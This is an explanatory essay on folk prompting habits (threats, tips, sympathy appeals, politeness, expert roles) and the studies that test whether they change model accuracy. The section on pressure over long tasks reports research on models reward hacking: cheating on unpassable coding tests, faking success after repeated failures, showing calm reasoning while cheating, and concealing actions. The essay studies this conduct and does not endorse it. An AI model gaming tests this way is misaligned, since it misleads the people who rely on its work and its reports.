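# Popular prompting habits and what they show about users' beliefs about AI models

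## What prompting folklore is and how a habit can reveal a belief

Prompting folklore is advice on how to address AI models that spreads among users by example and word of mouth, most of it untested. A well-known example is the remark by Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this along with other popular claims. Kurtis Beavers, a director on the design team for the Copilot assistant, instead advises users in a Microsoft article to keep to basic etiquette, because polite language "sets a tone for the response". Other users ask the model to play an expert in the field of their question. Early enthusiasts who traded tips in online forums were already trying this, according to *The Prompt as Practice* (2026), an essay on the history of prompting.

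Each piece of advice seems to rest on an assumption about the model. Threatening the model makes sense if it has something to lose, being polite to it if its answers take on the tone of the request, and giving it a job title if it knows more than it shows by default. But people who pass on such advice rarely state the assumption, and a phrase can work for reasons unrelated to it. Finding out what users believe therefore requires different evidence from finding out whether they are right.

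### Prompts, training and dispositions

A prompt is the text a person gives a model, including the request and any instructions around it. The company or developer running a product usually places a system prompt before the conversation, with instructions that apply throughout. Some products also let users write their own standing instructions, called custom instructions in ChatGPT.

Wording matters because of how developers train these models. A model first learns to predict text by training on a huge body of writing. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a product of this stage. People got it to translate or answer questions by writing a task description and a few examples for it to continue. Later training, called post-training, shapes how a model responds to people. An early form, instruction tuning, uses prompts paired with suitable responses, and it made models much better at following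 plain requests. *The Prompt as Practice* traces the many tips and hacks to the early period, when seemingly irrelevant changes in phrasing could alter the output considerably.

Post-training affects a model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as guessing when it does not know the answer. Dispositions are different from abilities, and the difference matters for folklore such as threatening the model. A threat gives the model no information about physics, so if it improves the answer to a physics question, it does so by changing how the model uses what it has already learned.

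Current models give users some reason to hope for this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four close variants. Given four tries, the top five models could solve every family, but on average they solved only 85.8% of the families consistently across repeated runs and variants. In the remaining families, the models had the ability but did not use it every time. A user who has watched a model fail at something it managed yesterday may reasonably wonder whether different wording would have helped.

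### Folk theories and the eigenprompt

Scholars of digital media use the term folk theories for the informal explanations that people build for systems whose workings they cannot see. Some observers of prompting, less flatteringly, compare it to magic. Making Science Public's *How to do things with prompts* (2024) likens prompts to the magic words that the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski studied in the Trobriand Islands about a century ago. Jules White, a computer science professor, similarly complains in a BBC column by Thomas Germain, reposted as BusinessGhana's *Do you have to be polite to AI*, that many people think "there's some magic set of words" that will make a model solve a problem. The comparison assumes that users believe in the words, which still needs to be shown.

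In *Don't worry about formalities*, a paper for the annual conference of the Association of Internet Researchers, Gunderson (2025) looked for beliefs in the text of one popular prompt. The "eigenprompt" is a set of custom instructions for ChatGPT that a user called @eigenrobot posted on X in several versions during 2024. Users bookmarked the October version about 7,700 times and two others about 3,300 times each. In February 2025 another user posted odd advice on dancing to electronic music from Anthropic's model Claude, and readers recognized the prompt from the tone of the answer. One wrote that they "can smell eigenprompt from a mile out". By then people were using the prompt with a rival company's model, and adapting it to their own taste as they shared it.

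Gunderson studied this online community ethnographically, mapped who had engaged with the prompt, and closely read its versions. The eigenprompt includes instructions to be sarcastic and push back, which she reads as a wish for a relationship with some friction rather than automated servility. She also finds folk theories in it. One instruction is to return "!!!!" if company policies prevent a straightforward response, which implies a belief that such policies exist and that the model can report when they apply. Another is to be dismissive of irritating requests, which Gunderson thinks reveals an assumption that the model has an inner life and can feel irritation. She concludes that such prompts are "algorithmic folklore", Gabriele de Seta's term for creative practices at the boundary between human and automated agency.

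Her case is stronger on what users want than on what they believe. A person can ask for a dismissive reply because the tone is funny, whatever they believe about the model. The bookmark counts are also weak evidence of belief, since they show that thousands of people saved the text but not that they used it. Anyone who pastes in a long prompt copies its assumptions along with its jokes, perhaps without reading every line.

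### Why a person might write a threat

A user who ends a request with a threat doesn't necessarily believe that threats work. The sentence takes a few seconds to type, so even someone who gives it a one-in-fifty chance of helping has a reason to add it. The user may also have copied it along with the rest of someone else's prompt, or a company may have recommended the habit, as Microsoft does with courtesy.

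A model may even have written the words or given the advice. In July 2026 *please and thank you not required*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, passed on as guidance the answers that Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok gave when its writer asked whether rudeness would affect their output. Coding tools can also draft the standing instructions they later follow. And sometimes a user who has just lost an hour to a bug is only venting frustration.

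People can be polite to a chatbot without believing it has feelings, so polite wording alone reveals little about what they believe. The forum writer types "please" out of a habit carried over from talking to people. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, Autumn Edwards, a professor of communication, and Sherry Turkle, who has long studied people's ties to machines, worry about what curt commands might do to human manners. "We have to protect ourselves," Turkle says. Beavers expects politeness to improve the output, but he denies that the chatbot feels appreciative. He attributes the improvement to the model's training on human conversations, which leads it to predict a reply that matches the wording it receives.

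Believing that a phrase works is different from believing a particular explanation of why it works. Brin's remark is a claim about results and doesn't give a cause. Someone who agrees with it might think that models fear punishment, or only that threats in the training text tend to come before careful answers.

A stated reason is the most direct evidence of what a person believes, especially if they offer it before anyone suggests one. But people also invent reasons afterwards for things they did out of habit, so it helps to look at what drawbacks they accept to keep using a phrase. Adding a threat to a prompt has almost no drawback, so the habit reveals little about how strongly the user believes in it. A rule against guessing means getting fewer answers, including some that would have been right, so a user who has noticed this and keeps the rule presumably thinks it helps.

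The timing of a habit can also help reveal the belief behind it. Suppose a model invents a court case, and the next day the lawyer who caught the error adds "do not make up citations" to her custom instructions. She has attributed the error to a disposition, something an instruction can change. If she had attributed it to missing knowledge, she would have had more reason to connect the model to a legal database. The clearest test would be to have users bet on how many more questions the model will answer correctly with a given phrase than without it. Someone who insists that threats work but would not bet ten dollars on them holds that belief weakly, if at all.

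Researchers often have only the prompts to go on, which reveal people's reasons less directly than interviews do. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations of 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the model to infer it. They suggest that users have changed their beliefs about what the model can infer from a shorter request. That is plausible, and the comparison gives evidence about the behavior of many people, which a single prompt cannot. But the shift could also have occurred because a different mix of people shared their conversations, or because users got lazier once they found that short requests worked.

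### How researchers test a phrase

Whether a phrase improves answers is easier to settle. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes prompt engineering, which tunes a prompt for one situation without trying to understand why it works, from prompt science, which makes claims that a test could refute, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics tests. Prompting folklore contains many claims of this kind, but users mostly check them informally, by trying the phrase on whatever they are doing.

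A proper test puts the same questions to the same model with one phrase changed, and repeats each question many times. The best-known tests of folk advice work this way and appear in Prompting Science Reports, a series from Generative AI Labs at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. In a sample question from *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the model must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer distinguish two quantum states with different lifetimes. The baseline prompt opens with "What is the correct answer to this question" and ends with a line prescribing the format of the reply. To test politeness, the researchers replaced the opening with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Everything else stayed the same, so any reliable difference in the scores must come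 from the opening.

The questions come from GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 of a larger set of 448 multiple-choice problems in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its makers kept a question only if both experts who tried it answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts did not. On the full set, people with or working toward a doctorate in the field scored 65%. Non-experts scored 34% after more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

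Report 3, which tested threats and tips, added 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the widely used MMLU test. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, so random guessing gets 10% right, and it includes more college exam-level problems. These changes widen the gaps between models' scores. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports a gap between GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo of 1 point on MMLU and 9 points on MMLU-Pro.

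Details vary between the reports:

| | Report 1 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | the same two, plus Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini |
| Questions | 198 from GPQA Diamond | 198 from GPQA Diamond, 100 from MMLU-Pro |
| Tries per question | 100 | 25 |
| Temperature | 0 | 1.0 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each next word is. Even at a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's answers in Report 1 varied from try to try. The reports therefore use three standards for passing a question: right in every try, right in at least 90% of tries, or right in a majority. Under the baseline prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate was 17.7 percentage points higher by the majority standard than when all 100 tries had to be right.

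The baseline is not fully neutral. In both reports, the researchers kept the system prompt that comes with the GPQA test, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." This is already a mild role prompt (an instruction that tells the model who it is), and it also tells the model to obey. The reports therefore measure the effect of adding a phrase to a prompt that already compliments the model. Testing "You are a world-class physicist" against this baseline would compare a strong role with a weaker one, and could understate the effect of a role compared with none. In Report 1, Meincke and colleagues found no evidence that removing the system prompt noticeably changed average performance, though results on single questions might vary. This reduces the concern for the two models in that report, but other models could still be affected.

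### Why one run can mislead

The repetitions are expensive, because asking 198 questions 25 times each produces 4,950 answers for each prompt and model. An invented example shows why they are useful. Suppose a model always gets 60 of the 198 questions right, always gets 38 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 100 right. Its average score is 110 correct, or 55.6%. Now suppose someone runs the test once without an added phrase and once with one that has no effect.

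On the 100 uncertain questions, the number of right answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7 questions. About one time in eleven, the useless phrase will come out ahead by ten questions or more, a gain of at least five percentage points, which is large enough that someone might post about it on social media. With 25 runs of each version, the standard deviation of each average falls to one question, and that of the difference to about 1.4. A chance lead of ten questions would then be seven standard deviations from zero and would almost never happen.

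Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over more runs reduces only prediction noise, so it cannot show whether another set of equally good questions would have given the same result. For a test of 164 questions and models that get about half of them right, Wang calculates that two single runs must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant, if the analyst ignores that both models answered the same questions. The same formula gives about 10 points for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. On the 164-question test, comparing the models question by question and averaging over many runs lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

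Report 1's results were noisy even after 100 tries per question. By the majority standard, GPT-4o scored 6.6 points higher than its smaller version, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.5 to 14.6.

How much a single run can mislead also depends on the model. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, repeated every condition three times and found standard deviations from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. A single run can mislead more when the test is short. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, found that almost 90% of results varied by less than a point over three runs, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on one test of 100 questions.

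The Wharton results also date from 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro among its legacy tests, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model tests had become saturated, meaning that they no longer separate models well. When a model already gets nearly every question right, adding a phrase to the prompt can barely raise its score. The Wharton results are good evidence about how the tested models handle multiple-choice questions with known answers, but weaker evidence about a current model working for hours on a software repair.

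Even a solid gain from a prompting habit would not show that the user's belief about the model is correct. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports a search for prompts deliberately unrelated to the task, which found some that substantially raised accuracy across several model families and sizes. So when a threat raises a score, the gain may have nothing to do with its being a threat.

A user has one question, one try and usually nothing to compare the result with, so they are in a far worse position than these researchers to judge whether a wording helps. The effect they see may still be real. In Report 1, the choice between "Please" and "I order you" changed GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, though such differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. Someone who happened to ask either question would have found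 a wording that worked better for it, and could easily have passed it on as a rule for all the others.

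## Threats, tips and appeals to sympathy

In March 2023, Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2024), was struggling to make a chatbot follow a long list of constraints. The chatbot was modeled on GLaDOS, the murderous computer in the video game *Portal*. After he added "or you will DIE" to the system prompt, the bot "behaved flawlessly".

Offers of money caught on later that year. Around the start of December 2023, a programmer who posts on X as thebes asked ChatGPT for the code of a simple neural network. In different versions of the request, she added that she wouldn't tip, or that she would tip $20 or $200 for a perfect solution. Search Engine Journal reported that, compared with the plain request, answers were 2% shorter with no tip, 6% longer for $20 and 11% longer for $200. These figures measure only length, and a longer answer can simply contain more padding, but Windows Central also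 claimed greater accuracy in its headline, *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*.

Woolf, who had "a strong hunch" that tips work, tested the idea more carefully in February 2024. He asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for stories of exactly 200 characters, 100 stories per incentive, and measured how far their lengths were from the target. The rewards included $500, world peace and guaranteed entry into Heaven, and the penalties included fines, death and abandonment by all one's friends. World peace did well, and the death threat did better in capitals than in lower case. But in most of the statistical tests, the lengths did not differ significantly from those of stories requested without an incentive.

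In a second test, GPT-4 wrote and graded one news article for each of 100 combinations of reward and penalty. The top-graded combination paired a promise to make the model's mother proud with a threat to fire it, two incentives that had done badly in the first test. An article written with no incentive also got one of the best grades. Woolf called the results inconclusive, though he also wrote that "there's definitely a pattern". He warned that picking out the few significant results would be p-hacking, or searching data until something looks significant.

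### A mother with cancer and a remark in Miami

The best-known appeal to sympathy is a prompt in Windsurf, a code editor made by Codeium. Willison (2025), in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, describes finding it by searching the editor's installed files for the word "cancer". In the prompt, the model is an expert coder who desperately needs money for its mother's cancer treatment, and Codeium has "graciously" allowed it to pretend to be an AI. According to the prompt, the model's predecessor "was killed for not validating their work themselves", and Codeium will pay the model $1 billion for completing the task without unnecessary changes.

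So the text did ship with the product, but Andy Zhang, a Windsurf engineer, responded that it was "purely for r&d" and that neither Cascade, the editor's coding assistant, nor anything else in production used it. His response leaves open whether the prompt had helped in the company's experiments. Willison had assumed recent models no longer needed such prompts, and wondered whether Codeium had test results showing otherwise.

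Brin made his remark three months later, on May 20, 2025, in an interview at a live *All-In* podcast event in Miami. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), an interviewer says he gets "sassy" with Google's Gemini and that this works for him. Brin replies that all models, not only Google's, tend to do better if you threaten them, "like, with physical violence". He adds that people "feel weird about that, so we don't really talk about that".

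The mood was joking, and the interviewer answered that he threatened the models "with not being fabulous". Brin said "historically" before giving his own example, a threat to kidnap the model, so he may have meant older models. He gave no figures, but he had just described working closely on the training of Google's models, which gave listeners a reason to take the remark as inside knowledge.

### EmotionPrompt and its percentages

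Users could cite scientific support for emotional appeals as early as July 2023, when Li, Wang and colleagues released *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They wrote eleven sentences inspired by psychological research on motivation and added them to ordinary prompts, a method they called EmotionPrompt. One sentence was "This is very important to my career", and others told the model to believe in its abilities or to take another look. None of the examples they discuss is a threat.

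Researchers tested emotional prompts on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction collection and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on the first set and 115% on the second. In a separate study, 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to open-ended requests, and the emotional prompts raised the ratings by an average of 10.9%.

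The first two figures are much less impressive in light of the paper's table, which lists both the average score over all eleven sentences and the score of the best one. By the average, the six models' mean accuracy on Instruction Induction rose from 51.65% to 51.98% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and from 47.97% to 50.02% when it contained five. Without examples, three of the six models, including GPT-4, did worse with the emotional sentences. On BIG-Bench, the mean rose from 10.16 to 10.61, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance.

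The 8% and 115% figures match the table only when calculated from the best sentence. With prompts written by people, that sentence raised the mean BIG-Bench score from 10.16 to 11.92, a relative gain of 17%. With prompts generated by a program called APE, it raised the mean from 2.39 to 7.47, a relative gain of 213%. The two gains average 115%, most of which comes from a five-point improvement on prompts that had left the models barely better than random guessing.

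Choosing the best of eleven sentences would produce an apparent gain even if none of them worked. If each useless sentence moved the score up or down at random with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the eleven would lead by about three points on average. The best sentence's lead on Instruction Induction without examples was 3.6 points. The human ratings are separate evidence, but they measure how good an answer seems to a reader, and an earnest tone might raise them.

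### Eight phrases, five models

In Prompting Science Report 3, Meincke and colleagues compared a baseline prompt with eight variations. They took the career sentence from the EmotionPrompt tradition and adapted the cancer story from Windsurf.

| Condition | Addition to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Career | "This is very important to my career!" |
| Puppy | "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" |
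| Punch | A threat to punch the model |
| HR | A threat to report the model to HR |
| Thousand | A tip of $1,000 for a correct answer |
| Trillion | A tip of a trillion dollars for a correct answer |
| Cancer | The Windsurf story, with Wharton paying the $1 billion |
| Email | A message from "Dan" to "Ethan": unless the model is right in all 100 trials, it will be shut down and replaced |

In tests with 25 tries per question, threats and tips had no meaningful overall benefit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only five differences from a model's baseline were statistically significant, one for Gemini 1.5 Flash and four for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, ten were significant, four for Gemini 1.5 Flash, five for Gemini 2.0 Flash and one for o4-mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had no significant differences on either test.

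Some differences would look significant even if no phrase had any effect. Testing eight variations on five models makes 40 comparisons per test, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of them would look significant by chance. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce five or more about one time in twenty, and ten or more about once in 50,000. But they aren't independent, because all eight phrases for a given model are compared with the same baseline score. If that baseline happened to be low, several phrases would look helpful at once. The significant results do cluster by model, with nine of the fifteen coming from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

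The researchers' summary of the report mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so a result here would need a p-value below 0.00125. The GPQA result highlighted in the summary, a difference of 4 percentage points between Gemini 2.0 Flash's baseline and the career sentence, has a p-value of 0.002 and would not meet that threshold. The five GPQA differences are therefore only weak evidence that any of the phrases matters. The ten on MMLU-Pro probably include real effects, and two of those are large enough to discuss.

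One of the prompts, the shutdown email, sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because the models engaged with the email instead of answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Flash did the same on GPQA. Any elaborate story placed around a request carries this risk, since the model may respond to the story instead of the request.

The other is the cancer prompt, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 percentage points. Besides appealing to sympathy, the prompt calls the model an expert, offers it money, mentions a killed predecessor and hints that it should check its work. That last hint alone might help on engineering problems, where checking a calculation can catch a mistake. Nobody tested the same prompt without the mother's cancer, so the gain can't be attributed to the appeal to sympathy. It was also the only notable improvement, and Meincke and colleagues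 regard it as a quirk of one model.

### How a useless threat earns a reputation

Threats can look effective even if they do little, because people often try one after something has gone wrong, when the next attempt might have gone better anyway. This may be why even experienced users swear by them.

Suppose 1,000 users each ask a question that the model gets right half the time. About 500 get a wrong answer. If they all start again and add a threat that has no effect, about 250 get a right answer and will remember that the threat preceded it. The other 250 can conclude that the question was too hard. Sending the same question again without the threat would have produced just as many right answers, but few people run that comparison when they are in a hurry. Woolf wrote from his own experience of the "confirmation bias after making a seemingly unimportant change and suddenly having things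 work".

A threat made in the same conversation can also improve the answer because it includes a correction. A user who writes "You got that wrong, and if you do it again I'll report you" is telling the model that its first answer was wrong, which leaves three choices on a question with four options. The correction would have produced the same improvement without the threat.

Effects on single questions make the belief even harder to give up. In Report 3, adding a phrase raised accuracy on individual questions by up to 36 percentage points and lowered it by up to 35. With so many differences, chance inflates the largest ones. If a single model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two prompts tried 25 times each has a standard deviation of 14 points. Still, suppose that a threat really does help on some questions and hurt on others. The user notices when it helps, because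 a failure turns into a success. When it hurts, the user sees only a wrong answer and won't learn that the plain question would have worked without trying it too.

Meincke and colleagues saw no reliable way to predict which questions benefit from which phrase, but later work suggests that a machine can do so to some extent. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six tests. They used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, none of which Report 3 had covered. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, with more variation on questions about social situations. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little difference on medical questions, and sentences written by graduate students produced broadly similar results to those written by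 GPT-4o.

The researchers then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. This gave more reliable gains than leaving emotion out and did better than the average fixed emotion, so the differences between questions aren't pure noise. But to train the program, they had to run the model on every training question with all six emotions and record which answers were correct. A person typing a threat has no such record, and using one fixed phrase for every question had little effect.

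*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found similarly small effects. Human-written encouraging additions to prompts improved accuracy by 2.2%, the largest change, while angry ones lowered it by 0.1%.

### Pressure over a long task

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short questions, and the only reasoning model in Report 3 (one trained to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering) was o4-mini. Pressure could also change how a model approaches a task with many steps, such as repairing software.

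The worry here is reward hacking, in which a model passes the tests for a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it does this. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back to it and recorded its internal activity. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted what the emotions had in common, which left 171 patterns they call emotion vectors. They could then measure how active the "desperate" pattern was at any point in a task, or strengthen it artificially (known as steering).

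In one experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as attempts failed, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering showed that the pattern affected how often the model cheated. Across seven such tasks, it cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the pattern most strongly and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it most. Strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced cheating. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so a user reading it would have seen no sign of pressure.

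The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for cases where such patterns lead a model to express itself and behave like a person influenced by an emotion. They say this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, compares the model to a method actor. Training on human writing requires the model to predict how frightened or desperate people behave. Later training teaches it to play an assistant, and in situations the developers' instructions don't cover, it may fall back on what it learned about people.

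This doesn't show that Brin is right, because steering changes the model from inside and a user can only send text. Text does affect the patterns. A message about an eviction notice activates "desperate", and one about a break-in activates "afraid". But the emotion in a user's message is a poor guide to the one the model prepares for its reply. In eight test messages written so that the two should differ, their correlation was only 0.11. When a user criticized the model, it prepared a calm pattern for the reply, and in all eight cases the "loving" pattern rose just before the answer. A story about a sick mother may therefore make the reply kinder but no more correct.

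*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applied ideas from criminology to reward hacking, tested threats more directly. The three models that cheated in its tasks, GPT-5.6, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, did so 68% of the time without added pressure. The rate was 86% after repeated failure and criticism, but 67% with a threat of shutdown. The researchers designed most of these comparisons after seeing their main results and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, threatening a coding agent at the start does little, while criticizing it after repeated failures could make it more likely to fake a success.

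*Breaking Bad* (2026) points to the same conclusion. It identifies an internal state associated with things going badly and finds that this state makes cheating more likely as failures accumulate. It predicts that such misbehavior occurs mostly late in long runs on tasks the model keeps failing, and much less in response to a single prompt.

Other experiments are harder to interpret because their messages differ in more than emotion. *Under Pressure* (2026) gave small models coding tasks followed by calm, urgent, shaming or otherwise emotional messages, and reported measurable shifts in behavior. But the "pressure" message includes the statement that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", and the "calm" one asks for the most truthful answer. A model that takes more shortcuts after the first message may just be following instructions.

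Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the patterns inside Claude may reflect the situation the model is dealing with, such as having few options left, rather than emotion. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a search for desperation patterns would also find patterns that track the situation. She points to Anthropic's results on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, where strengthening positive emotions led to more destructive actions and strengthening negative ones led the model to stop and think. Strengthening a pattern for "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as strengthening "paranoia". Peiris proposes applying the emotion measurements to episodes in which the model concealed its actions. If they stayed flat while other measurements detected concealment, something outside the emotional patterns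 would be driving the behavior.

Her account would explain why a shutdown threat and repeated failure had such different effects. The threat doesn't change the coding task, whereas a tenth failed test means that most of the obvious solutions have failed. In human writing, people often start cutting corners at that point.

### Wanting, withholding and imitating

A threat or a tip can express at least three different beliefs, and the evidence treats them differently.

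Users who offer tips or make threats may think that the model wants things, such as money or its own survival. If it wanted money, larger sums should work better, but neither a thousand dollars nor a trillion gave a dependable benefit in Report 3, and Woolf's results did not improve steadily with the amount. Models do have preferences in a limited sense. When Sofroniew and colleagues offered Claude pairs of activities, it consistently favored being trusted with something important over formatting data into tables, and preferred either to helping defraud elderly people. But these preferences are about tasks, and they give no reason to expect an imaginary payment to improve an answer.

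Another possibility is that the user thinks the model is holding back effort. The user need not believe that the model cares about the tip, only that mentioning one makes it do more. The longer answers that thebes got fit this belief, which was natural when many users were complaining that ChatGPT was lazy. Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to check it, because choosing one letter leaves little room for extra effort to show. Their results do count against the hope that models routinely know the answers to hard science questions and will reveal them when threatened.

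The third belief is that models imitate people, and that people try harder under pressure. Woolf considered something similar when he wondered whether models, like people, fear losses more than they value gains. Research on how models work supports the first half of this belief better than it supports the other two beliefs. The second half is misleading as advice because people under pressure also panic, bluff and cheat, and a model trained on their writing has learned about that too.

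## Telling the model it is an expert

A role prompt such as "You are a world-class physicist" tells the model whom to imitate, which seems sensible if models imitate the people who wrote their training text. That text includes physics textbooks as well as confused posts on homework forums, and a model that has only learned to predict text will continue either with more of the same. A user of GPT-3 could therefore hope that a prompt written like the start of a textbook would get a textbook's answer. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rationale for modern role prompts, which is that expert roles are statistically associated with approaches that tend to produce correct answers.

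Post-training weakens this argument. Developers train models to answer well whoever is asking, so an instruction to answer like an expert may add nothing. Schulhoff (2024), in *Is Role Prompting Effective?*, suspects this happened. He thinks roles reliably raised accuracy in models like GPT-3 but have unpredictable effects in later ones. His evidence for the early benefit is weak, mostly a memory that the role "Geographer" helped GPT-3.5 with questions about the size of African countries.

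Someone who tells the model it is a physicist might believe that the role adds knowledge, or at least gives the model access to knowledge it would otherwise not use. Or they might believe that the role changes the tone, vocabulary and level of detail of the answer. Developers have encouraged both beliefs, but tests of accuracy are relevant almost only to the first.

### What developers told users

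Google's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of the Gemini assistant, defines the persona in a prompt as "The expertise you want AI to draw from". It also offers a template that tells the assistant to use the expertise of the persona the user names. Anyone who learned prompting from this guide would naturally think that the role supplies knowledge.

Anthropic's early guide *Give Claude a role* claimed outright that a role significantly improves performance on complex math and coding, and illustrated this with a riddle. Two ducks are ahead of a duck, two are behind a duck and one is in the middle, so how many are there? Without a role, Claude answered five. As a "master logic bot", it answered that there could be anywhere from three to five. The second answer is better, since three ducks in a row fit the description. But the prompt with the role also included the sentence "Solve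 this logic puzzle", which hints that the obvious answer may be a trap. The guide also shows only one answer to each prompt, so the difference could be chance.

In a later guide, Anthropic promised "Enhanced accuracy" and a "virtual domain expert". In one example, Claude reviews a software contract. Given a plain request, it calls the agreement standard. Told that it is the general counsel of a Fortune 500 company, it advises against signing and objects strongly to a $500 cap on damages. But Claude also learns from the second prompt that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure, and it is asked for a professional opinion. A human lawyer who learned this would also worry more about a $500 cap. The two answers also describe the contract differently. In the first, the customer keeps ownership of its modifications, and in the second, the vendor gains joint ownership. The guide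 has a placeholder instead of the contract, so readers can't check which answer is correct.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's newest models, no longer says that a role will improve accuracy. It recommends a role as a way to focus "Claude's behavior and tone", and adds that "Even a single sentence makes a difference". In its example, the system prompt calls Claude a coding assistant specializing in Python, and the user asks how to sort a list of dictionaries by key without naming a programming language. Claude would probably have guessed Python anyway, but the role specifies it. So one sentence can make a difference simply by including a fact that the request left out, which calling the model "world-class" doesn't do.

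OpenAI's advice has mixed job descriptions with compliments. Its general guide, *Prompt engineering*, recommends starting with an "Identity" section that covers the assistant's purpose, communication style and goals, and includes a sample prompt for building websites that begins "You are a world class web developer". In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggested starting a prompt with a role of one or two sentences that defines the model's "function, context, and job", and putting tone in a separate personality section. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* presented this as a comeback for role definitions, which some users had written off as unnecessary or even harmful. The suggested structure brought back the job description but has no section for praise. The sample prompts in OpenAI's newer *Using GPT-6.2* don't assign a role. One of them tells the model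 to consider who will read a text and what background they need.

An earlier version of Google Cloud's guide for developers lists "Assign a role" among its best practices. A later version drops that item but keeps the persona as an optional part of a prompt. Calling a model world-class looks a lot like flattery, which Google Cloud tells developers to remove in both versions, on the grounds that it no longer improves performance and often makes it worse.

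Yet Google also publishes a template for agents that begins "You are a very strong reasoner and planner". According to Google's *Prompt design strategies*, researchers found that the template improves performance on tests in which a model must follow a complex rulebook while dealing with a user. Nine groups of detailed instructions about planning, risk and persistence follow the opening line. Any of these could account for the improvement, so the result doesn't show that the opening line helps.

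### From 162 roles to a toddler

The best-known early test of roles changed its conclusion between versions. Schulhoff quotes a 2023 draft as finding that interpersonal roles, such as friend or mother, "consistently" improved performance, but he doubted that the differences were statistically significant. The revised version of *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), which used newer models, reports that adding a role doesn't improve performance.

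Researchers tested 162 roles, 112 of them occupations, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using models from four families with openly available weights. For each role, they told the model either that it was that person or that it was talking to that person, and compared its answers with those it gave to the question alone. No role significantly improved accuracy. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. None of the roles had a detectable effect on two Qwen2.5 models, one ten times the size of the other.

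Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than those that didn't, and telling the model who it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was. Accuracy also rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. But with 162 attempts at a question that has four options, the model is likely to answer correctly under at least one role by luck. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing at random.

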